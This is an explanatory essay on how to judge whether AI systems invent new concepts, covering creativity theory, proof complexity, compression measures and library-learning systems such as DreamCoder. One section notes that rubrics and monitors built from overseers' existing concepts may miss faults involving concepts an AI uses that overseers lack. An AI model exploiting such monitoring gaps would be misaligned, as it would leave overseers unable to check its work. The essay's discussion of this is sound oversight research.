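# Measuring whether AI systems invent new abstractions, and why it matters for oversight

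## What a new abstraction is and why overseers ask

An abstraction is a named or reusable pattern that stands for many particular cases. For example, a programmer can write a function once to average a list of numbers, then use it by name on any list. Mathematical definitions such as "prime" are also abstractions. "Prime" stands for every whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, so nobody has to restate that condition each time. Similarly, a lemma is a small proved statement that later arguments can cite instead of proving it again.

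Most problem-solving uses abstractions that somebody else made. Recombination means combining existing concepts to produce something new, without adding a new concept. Conceptual invention means forming an abstraction that is absent from a stated body of prior knowledge and that makes further problems easier to state or solve. AI systems now solve research problems, and it is often unclear from a solution whether recombination or invention produced it. The difference matters to scientists who want to know what these systems can do, and to overseers, the people or institutions that must judge whether an AI system's work is correct and safe to act on.

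### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Many later writers start from distinctions drawn by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and separates three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity produces something new within the rules of an accepted style of thinking, such as a new sonnet. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. For example, chemists had assumed that every organic molecule was a string of carbon atoms, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string in benzene closes into a ring. This gave chemists the field of aromatic compounds to explore.

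Transformation is the closest of the three to conceptual invention, but the match is inexact because some combinations also need a new abstraction. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked 35 language models to link unrelated things by association, analogy and blending. A blend has to merge two ideas under an abstraction they share. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, one model proposed a "market colony" of independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control. The models did 10 to 16 percentage points worse on blends than on the other two tasks, and they struggled with finding the shared abstraction. The 75 people who took the same tasks scored below nearly every model, so recombination is hardly a weak point of current systems.

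Boden admits that no clear line separates exploration from transformation. Even a trivial rule change allows structures that were impossible before, so someone still has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Alan Bundy, a researcher in automated reasoning, developed this objection in a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). In his example, a rugby team explores the rules of rugby. The board that amends the rules seems to transform them, but it is also exploring a higher space of possible rules, under constraints such as safety and entertainment. Bundy added that for computers, a human programmer has usually built that higher space and so has done the hard part. Boden's answer is that exploration leaves all the starting rules alone and transformation alters some of them. Both can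 be right, because the description that fits depends on which rules an evaluator writes down as the starting ones.

Boden also distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to whoever produced it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody has had it before. If a schoolchild works out a textbook theorem unaided, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative.

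### Implicit and explicit concepts

Boden's categories barely describe what a new concept does for the person solving a problem. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2026), the mathematician Asvin G. gives a more mechanical account, in which a concept is anything that "reshapes a search landscape". The landscape is the tree of all the sequences of steps a solver could take. It is usually enormous. A ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step has 100^10 possible paths, or 1 followed by 20 zeros.

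An implicit concept is a learned preference about which branches to try first. The Go program AlphaGo uses a neural network to assign a probability to each legal move, then concentrates its search on the likely ones. The list of legal moves stays the same. An explicit concept has a name and adds new steps to the language used to work on a problem. The citizens of Königsberg wanted a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. By trying routes, they learned only that those routes failed. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four of Königsberg's landmasses had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. "Count the landmasses with an odd number of bridges" is a step that the language of trying routes lacks, and it settles the question for every city.

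Explicit concepts tend to become implicit. A student of graph theory today uses Euler's count out of habit. A language model trained on textbooks does too, so its use of the concept is not evidence of invention.

A model can define a term in writing halfway through its reasoning and use it from then on, which adds an explicit concept to the text even though the network's weights haven't changed. So Asvin G. seems to have concluded too quickly that Euler's step was still out of reach for AI, on the grounds that a model's concepts stay fixed while it reasons about one problem. The essay also predates the major AI proofs of autumn 2026, so its remarks on what machines can't do are a poor guide to current systems.

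### The mutilated chessboard

The standard example of a problem that seems to demand a new concept is a puzzle from the 1940s. A chessboard has 64 squares, and removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have exactly the right area. Can they cover the board?

Someone who starts laying dominoes will keep getting stuck, and each failure rules out one arrangement but gives almost no information about the rest. If we colour the squares in the usual alternating pattern, every domino covers one square of each colour wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing both leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. The dominoes therefore cannot cover the board.

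A search through placements can only place a domino, remove it, or record that an arrangement failed. Better choices about which placement to try next would find a covering sooner if one existed, but none does, so the search has to exhaust the possibilities. It then returns a "no" for this board, without a reason or anything that would help with the next board. The colouring argument rests on a fact about all placements at once, and that fact is not an entry in any list of individual placements, however long.

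*Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes the usual way to encode the problem for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formula has one variable for each possible domino placement and requires that exactly one domino cover each square. It doesn't mention colours, so a solver would have to come up with them itself. In resolution, the system of inference behind many such solvers, the length of even the shortest proof that the covering is impossible grows exponentially with the size of the board. At a 2018 competition, no solver could solve the 19 by 19 or 20 by 20 board within 5,000 seconds.

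The usual moral is too simple, because resolution still needs exponentially long proofs even when the colours are built into the formula. The formula becomes easy only for a method that can add up inequalities, which amounts to counting.

The other complication is that colouring is unnecessary. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. A solver can therefore forbid the horizontal pair everywhere, and any board that has a covering will still have one. Forbidding this pattern and one other shrinks the search so much that Heule and colleagues produced a proof for a 50 by 50 board in about a second. They noticed the pattern while reading proofs that a modified solver had generated. So some step from outside the language of placements was needed, but it didn't have to be the familiar one, colouring. An evaluator who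 looked only for colouring in the machine's proofs would have missed the idea they did contain.

### Five signs of a good concept

Asvin G.'s essay lists five properties that make a concept good. It gives examples but no measurements, though each property suggests something an evaluator could observe.

- Information density: one step with the concept does the work of many steps without it, as one count of colours replaces a long series of placements. An evaluator can give a solver the same problem with and without the concept and compare the number of steps, which is close to what compression measures capture.
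- Breadth: the concept helps with a family of problems. Colouring also settles the board when any two squares of the same colour are missing. The thing to record is how many problems get easier among those that played no part in forming the concept.
- Decomposability: a hard problem splits into parts that people can check one at a time. Before germ theory, a patient who failed to recover taught the doctor little. Afterwards a doctor could ask separately whether the bacterium was present and whether the drug killed it in culture. An evaluator can plant an error in a piece of work and see whether checkers manage to locate it.
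- Generativity: people can ask questions that they had no way to put before. Once mathematicians had graphs, they could ask how the numbers of vertices, edges and faces are related (V − E + F = 2 for any connected graph drawn on a sphere). Here the evidence is later work that uses the term and would be clumsy to state without it.
- Transfer: problems in separate fields turn out to share a structure. On a surface with g holes the same count gives 2 − 2g, which ties counting to the study of shapes. An evaluator would look for specialists in another field who take up the concept and prove or predict something with it.

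An evaluator can test for the first three within days. Generativity and transfer may take decades to show, and they depend on whether anyone uses the concept. None of the five measures newness. Colouring, for example, does well on several of them, although it has been a known answer to this puzzle for about eighty years.

### New relative to what

Whether colouring counts as a new idea depends on who is solving the puzzle. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess players solved the chessboard puzzle more often than other people did, and reported less of an "Aha!" when they solved it. They had no such advantage on a coin puzzle unrelated to chess. The chess players already had square colour in mind as a fact about boards, while the others had to change how they saw the problem to arrive at the same argument. A hint can also affect whether the idea counts as new. Craig Kaplan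 and Herbert Simon found, as *Insight into the ten-penny problem* recounts, that people solve the chessboard puzzle more often when its crucial features are more salient.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue for language models by asking "novel to whom?" They consider H-creativity nearly impossible to validate outside narrow cases such as open conjectures, and study P-creativity, which requires only a record of what a model has produced before. This is a practical baseline but a weak one, because an idea the model read in training but had never repeated would count as new. They also suggest that the gap between new to the model and new to humanity is closing as models absorb more of what people have written. That's plausible for public text, though outsiders can seldom inspect the training data to confirm it.

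A firmer option is to fix the body of knowledge in advance. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 published papers as 380 research proposals that looked new, and compared each with a small pool of earlier papers. The correct verdict on a proposal is "not new" if the pool includes its source paper and "novel" if the source is removed. They also judge proposals claim by claim, since even highly novel papers contain contributions that aren't new. When they inserted one established contribution into each of 100 novel proposals, their claim-level check kept 91 of them, compared with 76 for the strongest existing check.

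The level at which an idea is described matters as much as the pool, as special relativity shows. By June 1905, Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics, including the law for adding velocities, and had already described how to synchronise clocks by exchanging signals. *Convergences and Divergences* (Weinstein, 2025) compares his derivations from that year with Albert Einstein's. For Poincaré, synchronised clocks gave a convenient apparent time, but there was also a true time, defined by the ether. Einstein dropped the ether and made the procedure the definition of simultaneity. The theory therefore looks largely anticipated when described by its equations, but is new when described by its concept of time. Others were also working on the problem. The journal *Annalen der Physik* had published eight papers on the electrodynamics of moving bodies since 1902, and *The Genesis of the Theory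 of Relativity* (Darrigol, 2005) treats the story of a single stroke of genius as a myth.

Every human invention has antecedents of this kind. A test that counts any antecedent as proof of recombination would therefore classify Einstein's work as recombination, so we can't learn anything about a machine from such a test. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count everything as new, because every paragraph anyone writes is new if compared in enough detail. To make a usable claim that an idea is new, an evaluator has to specify the body of knowledge, the steps already available in it, and how finely ideas are being compared.

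### Why overseers ask

People build oversight tools from concepts they already have. A rubric lists the faults its writer could think of, and a monitor, a program that scans an AI system's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble, flags patterns its designers could describe. If a system uses a concept its overseers lack, these tools may not cover the faults that involve it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose coining words for the machine's. Evidence on how much rubrics miss is indirect so far. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, rubrics written before the scientists had seen any AI-written paper covered 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists later raised as reviewers. For scientific quality and impact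 the figure was 89%, or 75% when the criticisms from all papers were pooled. The rubrics missed ordinary criticisms, so these results show that lists written in advance are incomplete, but not that unfamiliar concepts are the cause. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and they may well be right about which comes first. For oversight, though, a concept counts as new if the overseer doesn't know it, even if other people have had it before.

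Mathematics offers a partial solution. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a computer checks every step. A proof that passes the check follows from its axioms and definitions whether or not anybody understands it. Asvin G. imagined an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis with 10,000 pages of Lean that introduce no reusable idea, and asked whether that would be mathematics. People can now ask that question about an actual proof of the hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, released in Lean in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many of the claims overseers receive, such as that a new model is safe to release, have no such checker.

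## What logic and information theory say about newness

A definition adds a new word, but it can't let us prove anything we couldn't prove before. An explicit definition equates a new term with an expression in the existing language. For example, we can let G(x) mean "x is greater than 3 and less than 10". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives two requirements for such a definition, where L is the old language and L+ is L plus the new term.

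- Eliminability: for every formula of L+, there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L+.
- Conservativeness: every formula of L that is provable in L+ is already provable in L.

Colouring the chessboard meets both requirements if the old language has coordinates and arithmetic. A square is dark when its row number plus its column number is even, so anyone can rewrite the colouring argument as one about even and odd sums. The result is clumsier, but it still proves that the dominoes can't cover the board.

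So the newness of a definition has to lie in how it affects the length of statements and proofs and the amount of search it takes to find them, rather than in what people can prove with it. According to the encyclopedia, however, eliminability only requires a translation for whole formulas, and the old language may have no expression that means G by itself. In that sense, a definition can add a conceptual resource without adding a new claim about the world.

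New axioms are different because they can add theorems. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, the result that certain sequences of whole numbers always fall to zero, even if they first grow enormously. The stronger axioms of set theory can prove it. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that when the existing axioms don't settle a statement, mathematicians are free to add either the statement or its negation. Someone then has to defend the choice on grounds other than proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so this kind of newness is at least easy to detect.

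Philosophers and psychologists have had a similar dispute about learning. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept they cannot already express. To learn "G" from examples, a learner has to guess that something is G if it is greater than 3 and less than 10, then check the guess, and anyone who can frame the guess can already express G. Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children first memorise the number words "one, two, three, four" as a list of nearly meaningless sounds, then work out the first few meanings one at a time over many months. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and the list acquires a meaning that their earlier ways of representing quantity couldn't express. Critics answer that a child who notices this must already grasp "one more". On Carey's account,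 number words get their meaning from their place in a system, so they resemble new axioms more than explicit definitions, and eliminability doesn't rule out their being new. It is less clear whether this answers Fodor, since he can still ask how the child was able to consider the pattern at all.

### What definitions and lemmas save

Definitions that build on one another can save a lot of writing. Call a person L1 if both parents are left-handed, L2 if both parents are L1, and so on up to L20. Each of these 20 definitions uses the previous term twice. If we replace every term with its definition, "x is L20" becomes a formula with 2^20 = 1,048,576 occurrences of "left-handed", one for each place in the family tree twenty generations back.

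Unfolding the definitions lengthens the text this much only if we do it in the most naive way. "The mother of x is L19 and the father of x is L19" mentions L19 twice, but "Everyone who is the mother or the father of x is L19" says the same thing and mentions it once. If we phrase all twenty definitions the second way, the doubling disappears. Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* generalizes this trick. Avigad's *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic* (2003) proves that definitions can be removed from any first-order proof in polynomial time, provided that the theory proves there are at least two objects. First-order logic is ordinary logic with "for all" and "there exists", and polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. So in first-order logic, names alone can never shorten a proof exponentially. It's an open problem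 whether they can in propositional logic, which has no way to say "everyone".

Lemmas shorten proofs far more. Logicians call the step of proving a lemma and then using it a cut, and Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every first-order proof with cuts has a counterpart without them. In 1979 Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov published results showing that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), bounds the length of the counterpart. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) constructs a series of formulas whose proofs with cuts grow only linearly. The sixth has a proof of at most 253 lines, but a resolution proof of it, which does without such lemmas, needs at least 10^19,200 clauses.

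Pudlák describes a construction by Robert Solovay that helps explain savings on this scale. Suppose a property holds for 0 and passes from every number to the next. Proving directly that it holds for 65,536 takes 65,536 steps. Instead, we can define a helper property that x has if adding 2^x to any number with the original property gives another number with the original property. The helper property also holds for 0, and it passes from each number to the next because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1). If x has the helper property, 2^x has the original one. We can build a helper for the helper in the same way. Five layers of helpers lead from 0 through 1, 2, 4 and 16 to 65,536, and a sixth leads to 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Each layer adds only a short piece of proof, and the theorem itself mentions none of the helpers.

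Orevkov (1984), in *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, put an upper bound on this growth by showing that the height of the lemma-free proof stays below a stack of exponentials, one for each different line of the original proof. Buss (2014), in *Sharpened lower bounds for cut elimination*, closely related the worst case to the depth of the formulas in the original proof, meaning how many logical operations are nested inside one another.

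This suggests that counting the new definitions in an AI system's proof is a poor measure of invention. Removing the name of a helper property adds little to a proof's length, but doing without the lemmas about it may make the proof enormously longer. Orevkov built his formulas to be extreme, and nobody knows how typical they are. The nearest figure for real mathematics comes from Barkeshli and colleagues, who report that the longest proof in Lean's main library in October 2025 grew from about 600 lines to 10^104 when written out in basic terms. That figure also comes from naive unfolding, so a shorter proof without the library's lemmas may well exist.

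Shorter proofs matter mainly because they are easier to find. With 10 options at each of 12 steps, a search has a trillion (10^12) paths to try. A lemma that halves the proof and adds one option per step cuts that to 11^6, or about 1.8 million. But if a system adds 100 lemmas and only that one helps, the search has 110 options at each of 6 steps, or about 1.8 trillion paths, which is more than it had with no new lemmas. A system that invents concepts freely therefore gains nothing unless it can also tell which ones to keep.

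### Measuring newness against a corpus

Information theory offers a way to compare an idea with a stated body of knowledge. The description length of an object x is the number of symbols needed to write it down in some fixed language. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

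To measure newness, we need the conditional version, K(x | C), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the corpus C as input. If C contains every mathematics paper published before 2026, a theorem from one of them scores low, because the program only has to locate the theorem and copy it. A simple combination of two known results also scores low. A high score means that no short program can produce x from the corpus.

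No program can compute K. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose complexity is above a million bits. That program would be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that needs a program of more than a million bits. The same contradiction arises when the programs can read a corpus. People can still find upper bounds on K, for example with compression software. So an evaluator can show that an idea is close to a corpus by producing a short recipe for it, but can't generally show that an idea is far from the corpus, because somebody may find a shorter recipe later.

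Even if we could compute K, it would be a strange measure of invention, because it gives its highest scores to random noise and ignores running time. Given any provable statement, a short program can try all possible proofs in order of length until it reaches a correct one. The proof it finds therefore adds almost nothing to the statement's complexity, however long the search takes. By this measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could never be very new. Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which Barkeshli and colleagues discuss, measures how long the shortest program takes to run, and so comes closer to the work that went into a result.

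Barkeshli and colleagues propose measures that refer to proofs directly. They define the efficiency of a proposition P as

E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

where l(P) is the length of the shortest statement of P, and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its cheapest proof. Suppose a theorem takes 20 symbols to state and its cheapest proof has 50 lines of 40 symbols each. Then m(P) is 2,000 and E(P) is 100, so people who quote the theorem save themselves a lot of work. The sum 123+456=579 takes 11 symbols, and if its proof takes 33, its efficiency is only 3.

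A theorem's score changes as mathematicians add definitions and lemmas. If a new definition lets people state the theorem in 10 symbols while the proof stays the same, E(P) doubles to 200. If a new lemma instead cuts the proof to 200 symbols, E(P) falls to 10, although the theorem is no less important. Brute-force results can also score well. "Dominoes cannot cover the mutilated 20 by 20 board" is a short statement, but its resolution proofs are huge when written in terms of domino placements. E(P) is a reasonable measure of how much work a result saves, but it doesn't show whether the result required a new idea.

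For abstractions, they borrow a formula from library learning, the program-synthesis method that the next section examines. The utility of an abstraction A is

U(A) = cost(corpus) − cost(A) − cost(corpus rewritten with A)

Suppose a 30-symbol pattern occurs 12 times in a corpus of 1,000 symbols. We store the pattern once, which takes 30 symbols, and replace each occurrence with a 2-symbol call. The rewritten corpus has 1,000 − 360 + 24 = 664 symbols, so the utility U(A) is 1,000 − 30 − 664 = 306. If the pattern had occurred only once, the utility would have been −2.

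A computer can calculate this, unlike K(x | C), once we fix the language and the rewriting method. Finding good abstractions is harder. Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that the time needed to find an abstraction grows exponentially with its size, so a system can only reach large ones by building them from small ones, as with the helper properties above.

### Is compression enough?

U(A) depends only on the corpus it is computed on, and many important concepts would have scored poorly when they were first conceived. Euler's count of landmasses with an odd number of bridges would have scored below zero if Königsberg had been the only problem in the corpus. It became valuable because people later used it on other problems.

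Asvin G. objects more broadly that compression misses the questions a concept lets people ask. The example is the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers that mathematicians use to study primes. It summarises what Carl Friedrich Gauss had seen in his tables of primes, but it also lets people ask for its value at a point on the critical line, the line on which the Riemann hypothesis places the function's nontrivial zeros. That is a natural question to ask about a complex function, and the answer tells us something about primes, but the question would be very convoluted if stated in terms of counting primes.

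Part of Asvin G.'s objection is itself about length, because a question that becomes natural has usually become shorter to state. In principle, a measure could credit a concept with every statement it shortens, including ones nobody has written yet. But there are infinitely many such statements and most are dull, so somebody has to use judgement to choose which to count. The objection seems decisive against scoring a concept on past work alone, but it is weaker against compression in general.

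### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy uses the history of physics to argue against the view that discovery is a search for shorter descriptions of observations. Jürgen Schmidhuber has championed that view. Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. His argument has five steps.

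1. Einstein described discovery as a cycle. Sense experience leads by an intuitive "jump" to axioms, and deduction leads from the axioms to consequences that people can test.
2. Induction, the inference of general rules from data, doesn't explain the jump, because there was too little data. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.
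3. Deduction doesn't explain it either, because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions.
4. That leaves abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Einstein imagined physical sensations. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating elevator in deep space sees objects drop just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is the equivalence principle.
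5. Language models manipulate the words of physics without any such experience, so they cannot make the jump. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems world models, simulated environments in which they can act and see what happens.

The claim in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* is narrower than the title suggests. The article reports that Zahavy concedes models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. The essay also limits its proposal to the physical sciences, so the 2026 AI proofs in mathematics don't directly refute it.

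Zahavy expects defenders of compression to reply that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data when he unified inertia and gravity. He answers that the simplicity only appeared at the end. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, rejected them by mistake, and published ten complicated ones instead. A system that always preferred the shorter description would have added Vulcan to Newton's theory and stopped. This is a good argument against any search that accepts only immediate improvements, but we can still use description length to judge the finished theory.

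The data available for developing general relativity were also less scarce than they may seem. Prediction error was a weak signal, but there were others. Experiments had shown that inertial mass (how strongly a body resists acceleration) equals gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it) to about one part in a billion. General relativity explains this equality, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. Newtonian gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, also conflicted with special relativity, and Zahavy grants that an AI system could plausibly find contradictions of this sort. Mercury's orbit counted against the theory's 1913 equations and confirmed the final version in November 1915.

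Several replies from 2026 question whether the jump needs a body. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues that a change of representation can play the role that Zahavy gives to imagined sensation. Farmer says a new representation helps if it makes some inference possible, or much easier, while keeping the structure the inference depends on. This again relates the jump to how much search is needed. Farmer's main example is a model that looked at a figure from a paper on gravitational waves and proposed that its central mathematical structure is equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. The model then verified the equivalence. Farmer presents this as a single case showing that such a step is possible, and proposes a benchmark to measure how often it happens.

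Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts, E = hν. Planck's proposal involved no bodily simulation, but they still think language models can't make such a move, because being wrong has no physical consequences for a model. They write that Planck had no data to compress, but he had measured spectra of radiation from hot bodies, and he found a formula that fitted them before he found the discrete amounts that explained it. In his case compression came first, and the new concept came from asking why the formula worked.

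They also report Zheng-Xin's point that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that there is more than one way to reach the equations. However, Feynman knew what result he was aiming for, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so the example is little evidence of whether a machine with Einstein's knowledge could have reached them.

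In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) doubts that there is a single jump to look for. Gangloff distinguishes four sources of new mathematical concepts: studying a mathematical practice itself, borrowing from the sciences, solving a stubborn problem, and connecting distant fields. Alan Turing's model of computation came from the first source, in this case the practice of clerks who followed rules. A program can score candidate formalisations by how many theorems they yield, but Turing first had to see a clerk's work as something to formalise. Gangloff conjectures that current systems stall at that step, based on AI results up to August 2026, most of which were constructions of a kind already named in the problem. On this view, success at one kind of invention is weak evidence about the others, so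 a test has to specify which kind it measures. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) takes a more modest approach, which requires only a computable default answer and a certificate that rules it out, not a full theory of the jump.

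## Program-synthesis experiments on learning and reusing abstractions

Program synthesis is the search for a program that performs a given task, usually specified by a few example inputs and their correct outputs. It suits the study of new abstractions because the experimenter specifies all of the system's prior knowledge as a small set of functions called primitives. A library-learning system solves a list of tasks with these primitives, looks for pieces that its solutions share, and stores them as new functions for later tasks. Anyone can then check what the system started with, what it added, and whether it reused the additions.

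### How DreamCoder works

Most later work starts from *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a system built to learn one subject at a time, such as editing lists or drawing pictures. The system repeats a cycle of three phases, loosely named after waking and sleeping.

1. Wake: the system searches for programs that solve its tasks. A neural network looks at a task's examples and estimates which functions the solution is likely to contain. The search tries the most probable programs first and keeps up to five solutions per task.
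2. Abstraction: the system rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms to expose common parts. It stores the parts that most reduce the combined description length of the library and the solutions.
3. Dreaming: the system trains the network, half on tasks it has solved and half on tasks it invents. To invent one, it assembles a random program from the library and runs it to see what it does. It then searches for a solution to that task and trains the network to predict the solution. A subject typically comes with only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a network on.

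Rewriting matters in the abstraction phase because solutions can share an idea without sharing any text. For example, one program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. Written with basic recursion, each program mixes its operation with the steps for going through the list. DreamCoder can rewrite both to separate those steps into a function that programmers call "map", which applies any operation to each element. This example has about 10^14 possible rewritings. The system represents them all in a data structure with about a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute.

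DreamCoder has both kinds of concept from Asvin G.'s account, with explicit concepts in its library and implicit ones in its network. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions that are plausible at each step. New functions reduce the depth but, like new lemmas in a proof search, add to the breadth. The network reduces the breadth by giving most functions a low probability on any given task.

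### What DreamCoder built

The list experiment used 218 problems with 15 examples per problem, half of the problems being for training. DreamCoder started with general functions for handling lists and added about 20 of its own. It first learned "filter", which keeps the elements that pass a test. It used filter to write a function for the largest element of a list, then used that to write one for the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. After six rounds of learning, a typical sorting program had five function calls, and the system found it in under 10 minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the starting functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

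The physics tasks were 60 laws and mathematical identities from AP and MCAT exam "cheat sheets". DreamCoder received numerical data that obeyed each law. It started with arithmetic and a few functions for processing sequences, but no built-in vector operations. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws. It first built vector sums, lengths and inner products, then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

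A third experiment started DreamCoder with even less, a minimal subset of the 1959 programming language Lisp that included a way to express recursion, and gave it 20 exercises like those in introductory programming courses. It solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of total processor time. It first reinvented "fold", which combines the elements of a list into one result, then the reverse operation, "unfold", and built its other list functions from those two. Computer scientists had already shown that fold and unfold are the most elementary operations of this kind, so DreamCoder had rediscovered a known result.

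Ellis and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. On drawing pictures and building block towers, no reduced version or rival method solved more than 60% of the held-out tasks, while the full system solved nearly all of them. A version that stored whole solutions without compressing them also did worse. Across task domains, deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, were associated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This correlation is weaker evidence than the removal experiments, because depth and success both rise during training.

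### Stitch and the arithmetic of reuse

The utility formula U(A) applies directly to programs if we measure their size in nodes of the syntax tree, where each function, constant or variable is a node. Suppose five programs contain the same six-node expression. A call to a stored function takes one node instead of six, and the definition takes six nodes, so the saving is

5 × (6 − 1) − 6 = 19 nodes.

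If only one program contains the expression, the net saving is 1 × (6 − 1) − 6 = −1, so storing it adds one node to the total. The same is true of an expression of any size s that is used only once, because (s − 1) − s is always −1. With two uses, storing any expression of three or more nodes reduces the total.

Reuse is therefore the minimum test of whether a system has learned a library. A function that appears in only one solution may have helped there, for example by splitting a proof into manageable steps, but it doesn't stand for many cases and so isn't yet an abstraction in the sense used here. The test is also easy to pass, since a system could reuse a function as simple as "add one" a thousand times.

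DreamCoder and Stitch both apply a version of this test by discarding functions that are only useful for a single task. Stitch, introduced in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022), is a much faster compression tool designed to replace DreamCoder's abstraction phase. It builds a candidate function from the top down and leaves holes for the parts it hasn't decided. For example, "3 + ?" might match 40 places in a collection of programs. Filling the hole to make "3 + (a × b)" can't increase the number of matches, so the total size of the 40 matching expressions is an upper limit on what any completed version of "3 + ?" could save. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more than this, it skips all completions of "3 + ?".

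On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch compressed programs as well as DreamCoder or better, while running 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and using about a hundredth of the memory. However, Stitch matches programs as written, so it can't detect that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number unless another program first swaps the terms. Bowers and colleagues showed that running one round of DreamCoder's rewriting before Stitch is enough to recover functions such as map.

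The researchers also tested whether the functions were useful beyond the programs that Stitch had compressed. In each of several collections of 250 drawing or building programs, Stitch learned at most ten functions from a random 80% of the programs, and the researchers measured how much those functions shortened the other 20%. On drawings of nuts and bolts, the training programs became 12.0 times shorter and the held-out ones 11.6 times shorter. The figures for gadgets were 4.0 and 3.9. So the functions captured something general about each collection, though the held-out programs were a random sample of the same collection and therefore similar to the training programs.

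### LILO and the knowledge a language model brings

DreamCoder spends much of its time rediscovering what any programmer knows. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by using a language model, OpenAI's Codex, to write programs from a description of each task. Their system also runs a conventional search, then compresses the solutions into new functions with Stitch. Another language model gives each new function a name and a short description.

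LILO solved an average of 77% of held-out text-editing tasks over three runs, compared with 44% for DreamCoder, and 49% of drawing tasks, compared with 29%. The library's contribution is less clear. Codex plus conventional search, with no library, solved 77% of the text-editing tasks and 38% of the drawing tasks. LILO's gain over this baseline was about 11 points on drawing, where its results had a standard deviation of 22 points.

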